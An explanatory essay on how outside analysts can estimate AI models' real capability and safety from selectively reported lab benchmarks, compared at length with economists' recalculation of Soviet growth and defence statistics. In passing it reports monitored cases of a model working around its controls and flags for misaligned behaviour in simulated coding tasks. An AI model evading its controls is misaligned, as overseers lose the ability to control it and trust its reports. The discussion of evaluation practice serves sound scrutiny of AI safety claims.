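# Estimating AI models' true safety and capability from selectively reported lab figures

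## Why a lab's published figures can mislead

The companies that build large AI models also produce most of the public evidence about them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors test each new model for ability and danger, then decide which results to publish. Selective reporting means publishing only some results, runs, settings or model versions, so that true figures give a false overall picture. Outside analysts have to infer how capable or safe a model is from the published results. Economists spent decades doing similar work with the Soviet Union's official statistics.

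The best-known evidence is the benchmark table. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a launch announcement usually compares the new model's scores with its rivals'. A system card (some developers call it a model card or model report) is the longer document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and Anthropic ran most of the tests in it in-house. Developers publish risk reports on a separate schedule and use them to argue how large the combined risks from all their models are.

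Both investors and safety graders read these figures. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an assessment of the company ahead of its stock-market listing, begins its case for a lasting lead with a 10.6-point advantage on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, though it bases its rating mainly on sales of a coding product. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence that included model cards, benchmark results and a company survey. Four of the nine did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, and the grades are based largely on public documents and company disclosures.

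Good figures help a company with customers, investors and critics, and the company does the measuring itself. This incentive doesn't prove that any given figure is slanted. In the same system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models, and it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

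### Three distortions

A figure can mislead because someone made it up. A true figure can also mislead if the lab measured many things and published only the flattering results, or if it used a flattering definition and most readers will take the figure to mean something else.

These distortions call for different checks. An outsider who repeats the measurement will catch an invented figure. Repeating the measurement doesn't expose selective reporting, because the published figure is correct and the problem is in the figures the lab left out. The outsider has to find those figures or put limits on what they could be. If the lab used a flattering definition, the outsider can recalculate the headline figure using their own.

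Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) describes a case where a score changed greatly with how it was defined. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, counting one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different idea of the model depending on which it was.

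### The points of choice

A company makes a series of choices before it publishes a result, starting with which test to run. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) compares the documents from one week in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models. The labs often tested different things, and even when they named the same benchmark, they could be using different versions, tools or settings.

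Developers can also choose which run to report. Small changes in the wording of an instruction shift a model's score, so a developer who tries several wordings has several scores to pick from. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with many plausible prompts. Most of the scores that developers had published were above the median result, whereas about half would have been if the developers had picked their prompts at random. This need not be deliberate, since a developer may simply report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

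Settings include the harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and reads its answers. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) found that, on one set of questions, any of four models could defensibly be ranked first, depending on the configuration. One of the four led by only one question and another by only three. The researchers could not run the leading commercial models under the same controls, so the size of the effect on those models is unknown.

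The version of the model tested matters as much as the test. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same network, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic chose which of the two to report for each test, and labelled its choice. A "helpful-only" version, without safeguards, also exists during training. A score for one version can be a poor guide to another, so *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, calls on companies to report safety results both before and after adding safeguards.

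Labs also choose whether to copy rivals' scores from other reports or rerun the rival models themselves. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download), 22 of which contained copied comparison scores. Only eight reports came from teams that had rerun the rival models under a common set-up. When a fresh score beats a copied one, the difference may come from the models or from the two test procedures, and the reader can't tell which.

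Finally, a company can publish nothing. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to 31 of them, and for only nine was the result available by launch. The developers may have tested more models privately. A row missing from a table is much harder to notice than a model with no published results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathered 101,843 results on 5,816 models, includes readers' inability to identify what a report omits in its list of problems caused by inconsistent reporting.

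### Which way the bias runs

A lab benefits from a high score on ordinary skills such as programming, but from a low score on dangerous ones, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon, because a high score on those can require it to add safeguards or restrict the release. Both incentives affect how much work the lab puts into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing power to bring out a model's best performance. The lab has reason to do a lot of elicitation when it tests ordinary skills and little when it tests dangerous ones.

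The UK's AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The simplest form of elicitation is to let the model work for longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the budget on FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, from the usual 1 million tokens (fragments of words) to 10 million. Scores rose by 11.7 percentage points on average, although the sample was only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. An analyst therefore cannot correct for weak elicitation by adding a standard amount to the published score.

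In some fields, including hacking, a model's score depends heavily on its token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that leading models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. A lab that reports only the 2-hour figure in a safety document is reporting a true measurement but understating the danger, because the models can complete tasks seven times as long with the larger budget.

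Stein-Perlman found signs of this in the companies' 2025 reports. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for its model Sonnet 3.6, while METR, an independent evaluator, had already got a score of 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap. Refusals can also make a model look less capable, because a model that declines a dangerous task fails the test even if it has the skill. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos 5.1 and took several of the model's biology scores from an earlier helpful-only version. Practice seems to have improved. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with strong elicitation in some of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

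A safety test that finds no dangerous ability is strong evidence of safety only if it would probably have found one that existed. If *q*₁ is the probability that the test brings out the ability in a model that has it, and *q*₀ is the probability that it signals the ability in a model that doesn't, a null result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). With even starting odds and *q*₀ = 0, a null result lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 9% if *q*₁ = 0.9, but only to about 44% if *q*₁ = 0.2. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains that testers can't learn *q*₁ without a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the ability. Without one, readers can't tell how much evidence "we found no dangerous capability" provides.

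Some figures can look good to one reader and bad to another. Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released, which is good news for a customer looking for flaws in its own software but bad news for a regulator. An analyst cannot assume in advance which way scores like these are biased.

### One model, two summaries

Suppose a hypothetical model is tested on 100 hacking tasks. Its safeguards block 40 of them, and it solves 18 of the other 60 on the first attempt. With the safeguards off, it also solves 17 of the blocked tasks, for a total of 35, and with ten attempts and a large token budget it solves 70.

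| What the lab counts | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on, one attempt, blocked tasks count as failures | 18 of 100 | 18% |
| Safeguards on, one attempt, blocked tasks left out | 18 of 60 | 30% |
| Safeguards off, one attempt | 35 of 100 | 35% |
| Safeguards off, ten attempts, large budget | 70 of 100 | 70% |

The lab's safety team can write that the released model solves 18% of hacking tasks, far below an alarm level of 50%, while its marketing team writes that the model solves 70% of them and beats every rival. Both teams are being honest, but a reader who sees only one figure cannot work out the other.

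According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's filters blocked nearly every biology question that the independent tester Vals AI put to Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, in 2026. Vals AI published two results for the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when the weaker model Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions in its place. It scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when blocked questions counted as failures.

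Although a professional tester had access to Fable 5, the two results give only wide bounds on its own accuracy, meaning the lowest and highest values it can take given the reported figures. Its accuracy is 55.56% if it would have got every blocked question wrong, and 100% if it would have got them all right and Opus 4.8 made every mistake in the combined score.

### What there is to estimate

An analyst may want to estimate any of three quantities, and published figures seldom measure any of them directly. One is the model's best performance under full elicitation, which matters for judging what a skilled and well-funded attacker could do with it.

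Another is how often the model misbehaves, or its safeguards fail, in real use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, for example, reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. It doesn't state either model's rate, and simulated tasks may differ from customers' work. Anthropic reported that in internal use of Mythos 5.1, fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions showed the model working around its controls. That could still mean up to 1,000 cases in 10 million completions, plus any that the monitoring missed. Question format can also affect safety scores, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends that evaluators report scores for both multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same test.

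The last quantity to estimate is how capable and safe a company's unreleased models are. Its staff may use such a model for months while outsiders cannot test it.

### The Soviet parallel

Soviet factories had output targets, and managers' bonuses and careers depended on figures that the managers themselves supplied. Ministries answered for the totals, and the state published some series and kept others secret. This left room to invent figures, select favourable ones or define them in flattering ways. In a seminar summarised in HSE University's *Lost in Recalculation*, the economist Ilya Voskoboynikov described one way that definitions could flatter. When many different products are combined into a single index of output, the choice of base year and base prices creates an opportunity for manipulation.

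Western economists, and a few dissident ones inside the country, worked around this in four ways. They recomputed the totals from their components and got growth rates well below the official ones. They used physical indicators such as tonnes of coal, which are harder to inflate than values in roubles, though Voskoboynikov finds that the data work better for coal and oil than for complex products. They questioned insiders. When formerly secret statistics became available, researchers could check the older estimates against them.

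AI analysts have one large advantage over these economists, because anyone with an account can query a released model, while nobody outside the Soviet Union could rerun its economy. The security company Gray Swan runs its own private safety tests on new releases and publishes every result in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and by November 2026 it had reports on 78 models. Access can still be limited, as it was by the filters on Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on that model because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions for 30 days. Analysts lose their advantage entirely when a model is unreleased. Outsiders could not test Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, and for a model like that they must rely on the same kinds of evidence the economists used: the producer's own figures, physical traces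 such as hours of chip use, insiders' accounts, and records that come out later.

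## Recalculating Soviet economic growth

According to official figures, Soviet national income grew more than eightfold between 1928 and 1950, and industrial output more than elevenfold. The main Western estimates were two- to threefold for national income and three- to sevenfold for industry. Few Western economists thought Soviet statisticians had simply invented the difference. *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (Harrison, 2000) recounts how these economists looked for a method of calculation that would exaggerate growth even if nobody ordered the statisticians to lie, and found that the prices used to value output had this effect.

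### "Unchanged" prices

To combine coal and tractors into one measure of output, a statistician has to give each a price and keep those prices fixed from year to year, so that price changes don't count as growth. Soviet planners chose the prices of 1926/27, mainly to control factories. Most factory targets were set in roubles, and at current prices a factory could have met its target by charging more.

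The fixed prices worked well enough for goods that factories already sold in 1926/27. A machine first produced in 1933 had no 1926/27 price, so someone had to invent one. In *Prices, Planners, and Producers*, Harrison (1998) reconstructed the procedure from the planners' files. In the early years, the factory set the price itself, using the product's wholesale price at the start of mass production or its average over the first three months.

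That price was too high for two reasons. Early units are expensive because the factory spreads its overheads over few of them, and prices in general were rising fast, reaching three to five times their 1928 level by 1937. The machine therefore entered the 1926/27 list at close to 1933 prices, and it kept that price after it became cheaper to make. A factory could report more output by switching to a new product, even if it produced nothing more useful. Economists call this hidden inflation, meaning price rises that appear in the statistics as output growth because new or altered goods enter at inflated prices.

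The planners knew about the problem. A 1934 document compared Soviet "1926/27" prices with American prices of the same year. The Soviet prices were about one and a half times as high for metal products in general, and for new products they were at least four to five times the price of imports. A 1935 reform required factories to scale down each new price, using the ratio of current to 1926/27 prices for a similar product they already made. But the factories chose the similar product, so they could pick one introduced in 1934, whose "1926/27" price already contained most of the inflation.

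The reformers barely changed the general level of the prices already on the list. They followed a rule that no ministry's total should normally change by more than 1 per cent, because a larger correction would have forced them to revise growth figures the state had already published.

The official index of industrial output also started too low because it left out small workshops, which produced about a fifth of industrial output in 1928 and declined afterwards. Adding them back reduces growth between 1928 and 1955 from about 21-fold to 17-fold.

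### Fast or slow growth from the same tonnages

Even with accurate prices, an economy whose structure is changing has no single growth rate, because the rate depends on which year's prices the statistician uses to weight the goods. Let *p* be the price of a good and *q* its quantity, with 0 for the early year and 1 for the late year, and let Σ mean the sum over all goods.

- Growth with early-year weights (a Laspeyres index): Σ*p*₀*q*₁ ÷ Σ*p*₀*q*₀
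- Growth with late-year weights (a Paasche index): Σ*p*₁*q*₁ ÷ Σ*p*₁*q*₀

Suppose a hypothetical country produces only grain and machinery.

| | Tonnes, 1928 | Tonnes, 1937 | Roubles per tonne, 1928 | Roubles per tonne, 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | 100 | 120 | 1 | 5 |
| Machinery | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

At 1928 prices, output rises 5.6-fold, from 200 roubles to 1,120. At 1937 prices, the value of the same tonnages rises 2.7-fold, from 600 roubles to 1,600. The results differ because machinery output grew much faster than grain output while machinery became cheaper relative to grain. Machinery therefore has more weight at 1928 prices than at 1937 prices. This is the Gerschenkron effect, named after the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. Both results are correct, and a common compromise is the Fisher index, the square root of their product, which here is 3.9.

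Hidden inflation raises the official figure further. If half of the 1937 machinery is a new model, no better than the old one, but the factory lists it at a "1926/27" price of 20 roubles a tonne, the official total for 1937 becomes 1,620 roubles and official growth becomes 8.1-fold. Hidden inflation accounts only for the step from 5.6 to 8.1. The rest of the gap between the official figure and a critic's 2.7 comes from the choice of base year, so the critic would be wrong to call the whole difference a deception.

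The American economist Abram Bergson rebuilt the Soviet national accounts and found that output grew 2.75-fold between 1928 and 1937 (about 12% a year) using 1928 price weights, but only 1.62-fold (about 5.5% a year) using 1937 weights. The official figure was 3.86-fold, or about 16% a year. Soviet statisticians got the higher of two defensible answers by using an early base year, and hidden inflation and other biases raised it further.

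The choice of weights mattered much less once the most rapid industrialisation was over. Bergson got 3.5-fold growth from 1928 to 1955 at 1937 weights and 3.35-fold at 1950 weights.

### Bergson's accounts

Bergson's main problem was that Soviet prices were a poor guide to what goods cost to produce. The state taxed some products heavily and subsidised others, set wages administratively, and charged factories nothing for using land or capital. Bergson therefore revalued output at what he called adjusted factor cost. He removed the indirect taxes, added back the subsidies, and tried to bring prices closer to the cost of the labour, capital and land used in each product.

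Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, describes this standard as a compromise. Bergson used it to measure the change in what the economy could produce for Soviet consumers. He did not expect it to show how satisfied they were, since shops often lacked the things they wanted. He also published his calculations, so later economists could change an assumption and see how much the result changed.

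### Counting physical output

Other economists distrusted rouble totals and used physical quantities instead. G. Warren Nutter and Donald Hodgman collected published output series for individual products, in units such as tractors or kilowatts of transformer capacity, and combined them using their own weights. Nutter's index of civilian industry grew 6.8-fold from 1928 to 1955 with 1928 weights and 4.6-fold with 1955 weights.

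This removes the inflated prices but understates growth when products improve. If a factory starts making tractors twice as powerful but makes the same number, a count of tractors shows no growth. The fewer and broader the product groups, the more improvement the index misses. Hodgman had 23 series for machinery. Nutter had 38, plus 50 for miscellaneous equipment, but still called any machinery index "largely arbitrary and unreliable".

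Richard Moorsteen did the most to deal with this. He tracked 191 machinery products and tried to match each old model with its replacement. When the International tractor replaced the Fordson-Putilovets, for instance, he counted it as two of the old ones because it was twice as heavy and powerful. His growth rates were higher than Nutter's and Hodgman's.

Gerschenkron valued Soviet civilian machinery at American prices of 1939 instead of rouble prices, and found that output had grown about 5.3-fold between 1928 and 1937. The official figure for all machinery was 11-fold. The choice of price weights can explain much of this gap, so it is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it looks. For the same years Moorsteen got 17.9-fold growth at 1928 prices, 8.9-fold at 1937 prices and 5.5-fold at 1955 prices. Gerschenkron's dollar prices worked like late-year weights because American factories in 1939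 were already mass-producing machines that had been costly novelties in the Soviet Union of 1928.

Harrison took the Fisher average of Moorsteen's early-weight and late-weight figures and got 12.6-fold growth in machinery up to 1937. The official figure, corrected for small workshops, was 10.2-fold. So the official index seems to have slightly understated machinery growth in the 1930s, even though hidden inflation should have been worst in machinery because it had the most new products.

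Machinery prices, unlike most others, were falling as mass production began, so new machines did not enter the list at inflated prices. The distortion arose when statisticians added machinery to everything else. Consumer goods changed little and were still counted at their low 1926/27 prices while their actual prices rose, so their share of the total was too small. The total therefore gave too much weight to the fastest-growing industries and overstated growth. In 1937 heavy industry, defence and machine-building made up 50% of industrial output at 1926/27 prices but only 35% at current factory prices.

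Harrison estimates that hidden inflation made official industrial growth over the longer period from 1928 to 1955 look two and a half to three times as large as it was. Harrison also rejects the common practice among critics of Soviet statistics of trusting the lowest estimate. Nutter's and Hodgman's figures were lower than Moorsteen's because they missed more of the improvement in the machines.

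### The CIA's sector accounts

Until 1956 these economists had very little data. In *The Validity of Soviet Economic Statistics*, an article written for the CIA, Allen recalls that under Stalin even a report on samovar production was a state secret. The statistical handbooks that began to appear in 1956 were thin by American standards, but they gave analysts a starting point.

The CIA built on Bergson's work. According to Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, the agency's analysts first tried to strip out inflation by estimating price indexes for categories of spending, such as consumption and investment. That mostly failed. They then estimated real growth separately for each producing sector, such as industry, agriculture and transport, and added up the results. In simplified form, total growth is Σ*w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ, where *g*ᵢ is the growth of sector *i* and *w*ᵢ is its share of national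 output at factor cost. The weights improved when researchers at Duke University pieced together Soviet tables showing what each industry bought from the others.

The CIA found that Soviet industry grew by an average of 8.6% a year in 1956–59 and 6.7% in 1960–63, about two percentage points below the official claims. It found that the whole economy grew by only 2.5% in 1963. President Johnson sent a delegation to brief West European governments on the slowdown, and the agency held a press conference, where reporters seemed more interested in why it was publishing the figure than in the figure itself. Their suspicion was reasonable, since the CIA was no more neutral than the Soviet government. Its figures were credible mainly because outside economists could examine much of the method.

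### Khanin's cross-checks

The best-known recalculation from inside the Soviet Union came from Grigorii Khanin, an economist in Novosibirsk. He first published his results in an academic journal in 1981–82, so guardedly that the British economist Alec Nove had to decipher them for Western readers. In 1987 Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin published an article for the general public, "Crafty Figures", in the literary magazine *Novy Mir*. They estimated that national income grew roughly six- to sevenfold from 1928 to 1985, compared with about ninetyfold in the official statistics.

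Khanin did not believe that any single method could measure Soviet output well. *Whether Soviet Economy Needs to Be Protected by the Crafty Figures?* (Khanin, 2016) lists six methods for industry, three for total output and three for construction, most of them based on physical quantities. One typical method inferred overall growth from a few physical indicators, such as electricity generated or freight carried. If several such estimates agree, an error in any one of them matters less. But agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a flaw, and most physical measures, like Nutter's index, miss improvements in quality.

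### The estimates compared

No single Western series covers 1928 to 1985. *Trends in Soviet labour productivity, 1928–1985* (Harrison 1998) combines Moorsteen and Powell's estimates for the early decades with the CIA's for the later ones. Harrison considers these the most reliable available. The table also combines them, using growth figures that Harrison and Khanin report for the years before and after 1950.

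| Growth of national income | 1928–50 | 1950–85 | 1928–85 | Average per year, 1928–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 8.4-fold | 10.2-fold | 86-fold | 8.1% |
| Moorsteen and Powell, then CIA | 2.5-fold | 4.3-fold | 10.5-fold | 4.2% |
| Khanin | 1.7-fold | 3.8-fold | 6.6-fold | 3.4% |

The totals match what Selyunin and Khanin wrote in 1987. Compounding makes the disagreements look larger. The official total is 13 times Khanin's, but the two annual rates differ by less than five percentage points. Khanin's annual rate differs from the Western economists' by less than one point.

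The rows measure slightly different things. The CIA's figures include services, which grew slowly in the Soviet Union, while the official figures and Khanin's leave most of them out. When Khanin removed services from the CIA's estimate for 1950–80, estimated growth rose from 3.9-fold to 4.5-fold, compared with 3.7-fold in his own estimate. However, the CIA later revised its series, and in the version Harrison uses, growth from 1950 to 1987 averages 3.8% a year, the same as Khanin's.

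All three sources show growth slowing sharply, but they differ on how far it fell. The official rate fell from 10.2% a year in the 1950s to 3.5% in the early 1980s, and the CIA's estimate fell from 5.2% to 1.8%. Khanin's estimate for the 1950s was higher than the CIA's, at 7.2%, but his estimate for the early 1980s was only 0.6%, too little to raise output per person. For a government judging how much trouble the Soviet economy was in, the difference between 1.8% and 0.6% mattered more than total growth since 1928.

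Comparing the size of the Soviet economy with that of another country was harder than measuring its growth. Estimates from the 1980s of Soviet income per person ranged from 12% to 57% of the American level. The CIA had two figures for 1989, 57% at dollar prices and 34% at rouble prices, because the choice of prices affects comparisons between countries as much as comparisons between years.

### The law of equal cheating

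The distortions described so far came from people following the rules, but Soviet managers also lied. They reported output that didn't exist, which they called *pripiski*, or "add-ons". The temptation was strong, because a factory director who missed the plan by one percentage point could lose a monthly bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary.

In 1956 Nove argued that managers had no reason to pad their output reports more in one year than in another, so padding would raise the level of reported output but not its growth rate. He called this the law of equal cheating. If true output is *Y* and managers add a fraction *c*, they report (1 + *c*)*Y*. When *c* stays the same, the factor 1 + *c* cancels out of the ratio between one year's reported output and the next.

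When *c* changes from one year to the next, the reported growth ratio is off by a factor of (1 + *c*₁)/(1 + *c*₀). If output grows by 3% while padding rises from 5% to 7% of output, reported growth is about 5%. The same rise in padding spread over twenty years would add only about 0.1 percentage points a year. The law is therefore much more reliable for growth over decades than for growth in a particular year.

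Nove had no hard evidence that padding was constant, and other economists suspected that managers cheated more when plans were more ambitious. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, checked this against Communist Party files, which contain 88 substantiated cases of padding from 1943 to 1962. The cases cluster in three waves, during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. Where the amount is known, false output averaged 22% of the plan. Years with more cases also had larger ones, which suggests that fraud itself rose in those years, since a crackdown would have caught more minor offences. But 88 detected cases over twenty years are too few to show how much padding distorted the national totals.

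The wave of cheating in 1960 was caused by a campaign that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, launched at the end of 1958. He wanted to match American meat consumption per person by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tonnes to more than 20 million. The province of Riazan promised very large increases and at first reported achieving them. Its officials slaughtered breeding stock, recorded future deliveries as already made and counted some meat more than once as it circulated between provinces. Other regions copied them. Riazan's party leader shot himself when the scandal broke. Anyone who had assumed that the level of cheating stayed the same from year to year would have mistaken the fraud for a boom in meat production.

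The law can also fail when the method of counting changes, even if nobody falsifies a report. From 1933 the state estimated the grain crop as it stood in the field, before losses in cutting, transport and storage. In 1952 Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's deputies, announced a harvest of 130 million tonnes. Khrushchev later admitted that only about 92 million had reached the barns. Field estimates can still be used to compare two years if the share lost stays steady, but they can't be compared with barn figures from before 1933 or with the figures that replaced them after Stalin's death.

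Statisticians had good reason not to insist on lower numbers. *Those Fishy-Looking Russian Economic Stats*, a news article in Johnson's Russia List, reports that Nikolai Osinsky, who ran one of the main statistical agencies, circulated figures showing that the 1931 and 1932 harvests were well below quota. He clashed with the authorities again over low figures in 1936, and the state executed him during the Great Terror.

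The CIA made its own grain estimates from evidence that Soviet officials could not adjust. In 1957, Noren reports, it assessed Khrushchev's programme to plough up new land by comparing the soil and climate with those of Canada's wheat belt and studying sixteen years of yields from similar Soviet regions. It concluded that average yields would be little more than half what official statements implied. By the 1970s its analysts were combining weather records with satellite images. They could identify a very good or very bad harvest, but in most years the margin of error was too wide for them to estimate how much grain the country would need to import.

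After the Soviet collapse, firms that had exaggerated output to earn bonuses began hiding it to avoid tax, while some still exaggerated to get loans or subsidies. As the Jamestown Foundation pointed out, nobody could be sure whether reported output was too high or too low, so the law became useless.

Nove's law applies only to padding. Hidden inflation does not cancel out in the same way, because each new generation of products can be introduced at a higher price than the last, so the overstatement grows from year to year and raises the measured growth rate. Anyone who tracks an AI company's progress through its own published scores relies on an assumption like Nove's, that the company chose its tests and settings about as favourably for the new model as for the old one.

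### Can the figures be corrected at all?

The economist Steven Rosefielde argued in 2003 that the data underlying Soviet growth statistics were corrupt and that the CIA's adjustments had not fixed them. Even after every available correction, he wrote, the statistics showed Russia growing somewhat faster than America and Europe from the 1960s to the 1980s. Economic theory holds that an economy without markets or private property should do worse than that.

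In *Postwar Russian Economic Growth*, Harrison (2003) disputes both Rosefielde's facts and his theory. Rosefielde compared total output, but output per person is the fairer comparison, and the CIA had removed more of the distortion from its figures than Rosefielde had from his lowest series. On the CIA's later figures, Soviet output per person grew by 2.5% a year between 1961 and 1980, compared with 2.6% in the United States and 3.1% in Western Europe. Countries that started from a similar income mostly grew faster, with Greece and Spain at about 5%. The Soviet performance was mediocre and needs no special explanation. As for the theory, Harrison argues that a poor country can grow for decades by forcing resources into new factories, even if it uses them wastefully.

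Rosefielde was right to treat a surprising result as a reason to look for errors. But a theory about which system works better can't replace a measurement, because the measurements are supposed to test the theory. Rosefielde and Harrison agree that Soviet prices did not reflect what goods were worth to consumers. They disagree about whether an index built on corrected costs is still meaningful. Harrison says it measures the growth of productive capacity.

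Khanin's criticism of the CIA was narrower. He accepted that one could recalculate Soviet growth, but thought the agency had relied too heavily on official data. He said it used official growth rates for part of industrial output and all of investment. He pointed out that in its estimates for the 1970s, machinery output rose by 90%, while output of iron and steel rose by 28% and of other metals by 51%. Khanin thought this was impossible. It is at least suspicious, though machinery output can grow faster than metal output if factories make more sophisticated machines from each tonne.

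Harrison calculates that the CIA's estimate of machine-building growth from 1951 to 1987 was 5.6 percentage points a year below the official rate. Although the agency was criticized for overstating Soviet growth, the economist Michael Boretsky accused it in 1987 of understating growth by failing to count new and improved products.

The CIA mainly complained that Khanin had not made his method clear. In 1991 a panel of five economists, reviewing the CIA's work for the House intelligence committee, called his approach naive and said that nobody could reproduce his results. Khanin replied that Nove had reproduced them from two articles, but conceded that his full calculations had come out only that year, too late for the panel. The CIA had already admitted in 1988 that its investment estimates were wrong, but still defended its figures for total output.

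M. R. Eidelman, who had worked on the statistical office's national totals for many years, gave Khanin some support. In 1992–93 he used the office's unpublished records to make his own estimates, which showed even lower growth than Khanin's. Harrison writes that the archives opened after the Soviet collapse confirmed how hidden inflation worked, but not how large it was. Economists still have to infer its size by comparing the official series with the independent estimates they trust most.

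## Soviet defence spending and the evidence of insiders and archives

Economists who recalculated Soviet growth had long official series to correct, but the Soviet state published only one number a year for defence, with no breakdown. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the budget put defence at 17 to 18 billion roubles each year. That was 2.8% of gross national product (GNP) in 1980, and the share seemed to be falling because the economy was growing in rouble terms. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calls this "a transparent lie".

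Soviet defence figures had once been mostly accurate, but archival records show that the government understated its military budget from 1931 to 1933 to influence disarmament talks in Geneva. It kept a true set of accounts for the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. It continued to understate the budget for two more years to smooth the return to accurate figures. The later deception began some time before 1960. That year, the state spent 15.3 billion roubles on defence but reported 9.3 billion.

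Yuri Masliukov and Evgenii Glubokov, who had both served on the commission in charge of the arms industry, described in 1999 how the Soviet Union understated its defence budget. Accountants moved weapons purchases and military research to the budget heading for the "national economy", which left mainly the running costs of the armed forces under "defence". The government wanted to look moderate because it kept proposing mutual cuts in military budgets while its own spending rose. The published figure was therefore probably a real cost, but it left out much of what readers would assume "defence" included.

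### Counting the weapons and pricing them

The CIA ignored the official figure and built its own total from the bottom up, with what it called the building-block method. Its analysts used satellite images and other intelligence to estimate how many soldiers, tanks, aircraft and ships the Soviet Union had or bought each year. They priced each item at what it would cost in the United States and added up the results. If *q*ᵢ is the quantity of item *i* and *p*ᵢ its dollar price, the dollar cost is Σ*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ.

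To get a total in roubles, the analysts used Soviet prices where they had them. Where they didn't, mostly for weapons, they multiplied the dollar cost by a conversion ratio *r*ᵢ, the number of roubles the Soviet Union needed to produce what one dollar would buy in America. The rouble cost of those items is then Σ*r*ᵢ*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ. In *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure*, written for a congressional subcommittee, Becker (1980) considers these ratios the weakest part of the method. Analysts could count missile silos in satellite images, but the images didn't show the inside of a factory or its accounts.

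The table applies the method to a hypothetical army.

| | Quantity | Dollar price each | Cost in dollars | Rouble price or ratio | Cost in roubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,000 | 500,000 | 500 million | 0.3 roubles per dollar | 150 million |
| Aircraft | 100 | 5 million | 500 million | 0.3 roubles per dollar | 150 million |
| Soldiers | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 million | 2,000 roubles each | 200 million |
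| Total | | | 2,000 million | | 500 million |

The dollar total is for comparison with American spending. The rouble total, divided by GNP, gives the "burden" of defence. CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* explains the usual assumption behind this measure, that producing a billion roubles of military goods means forgoing a billion roubles of civilian ones.

Suppose the analysts learn that the arms factories need 0.6 roubles per dollar of weapons instead of 0.3. The rouble total rises from 500 to 800 million, and in an economy of 10 billion roubles the burden rises from 5% to 8%. The army has the same equipment as before, and the dollar total is still 2 billion. The CIA said that something like this happened to its estimates in 1976.

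### The 1976 revision

In May 1976 the agency announced that it had roughly doubled its rouble estimates. It put Soviet defence spending in 1975 at 50 to 55 billion roubles, in 1970 prices, using the American budget's definition of defence. On a broader definition, closer to Soviet practice, the estimate was 55 to 60 billion, up from 34 billion a year earlier. The estimated growth rate rose from 3% a year to between 4 and 5%, and the estimated defence burden rose from less than 8% of GNP to between 11 and 13%.

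Noren reports that the agency attributed about 90% of the increase to "changes in our understanding of ruble prices and costs" and very little to the discovery of more weapons. Its view of the size and strength of the Soviet forces stayed the same, and its dollar estimates changed little. Analysts had assumed that Soviet arms factories were far more efficient than civilian ones, but Edward Proctor, a senior CIA official, told Congress that "the Soviet military production complex is about half as efficient as we thought".

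Critics who wanted higher American spending took the revision as proof that the Soviet leaders were determined to gain military superiority. Representative Les Aspin drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that a country already spending so much would find it hard to expand its forces much further.

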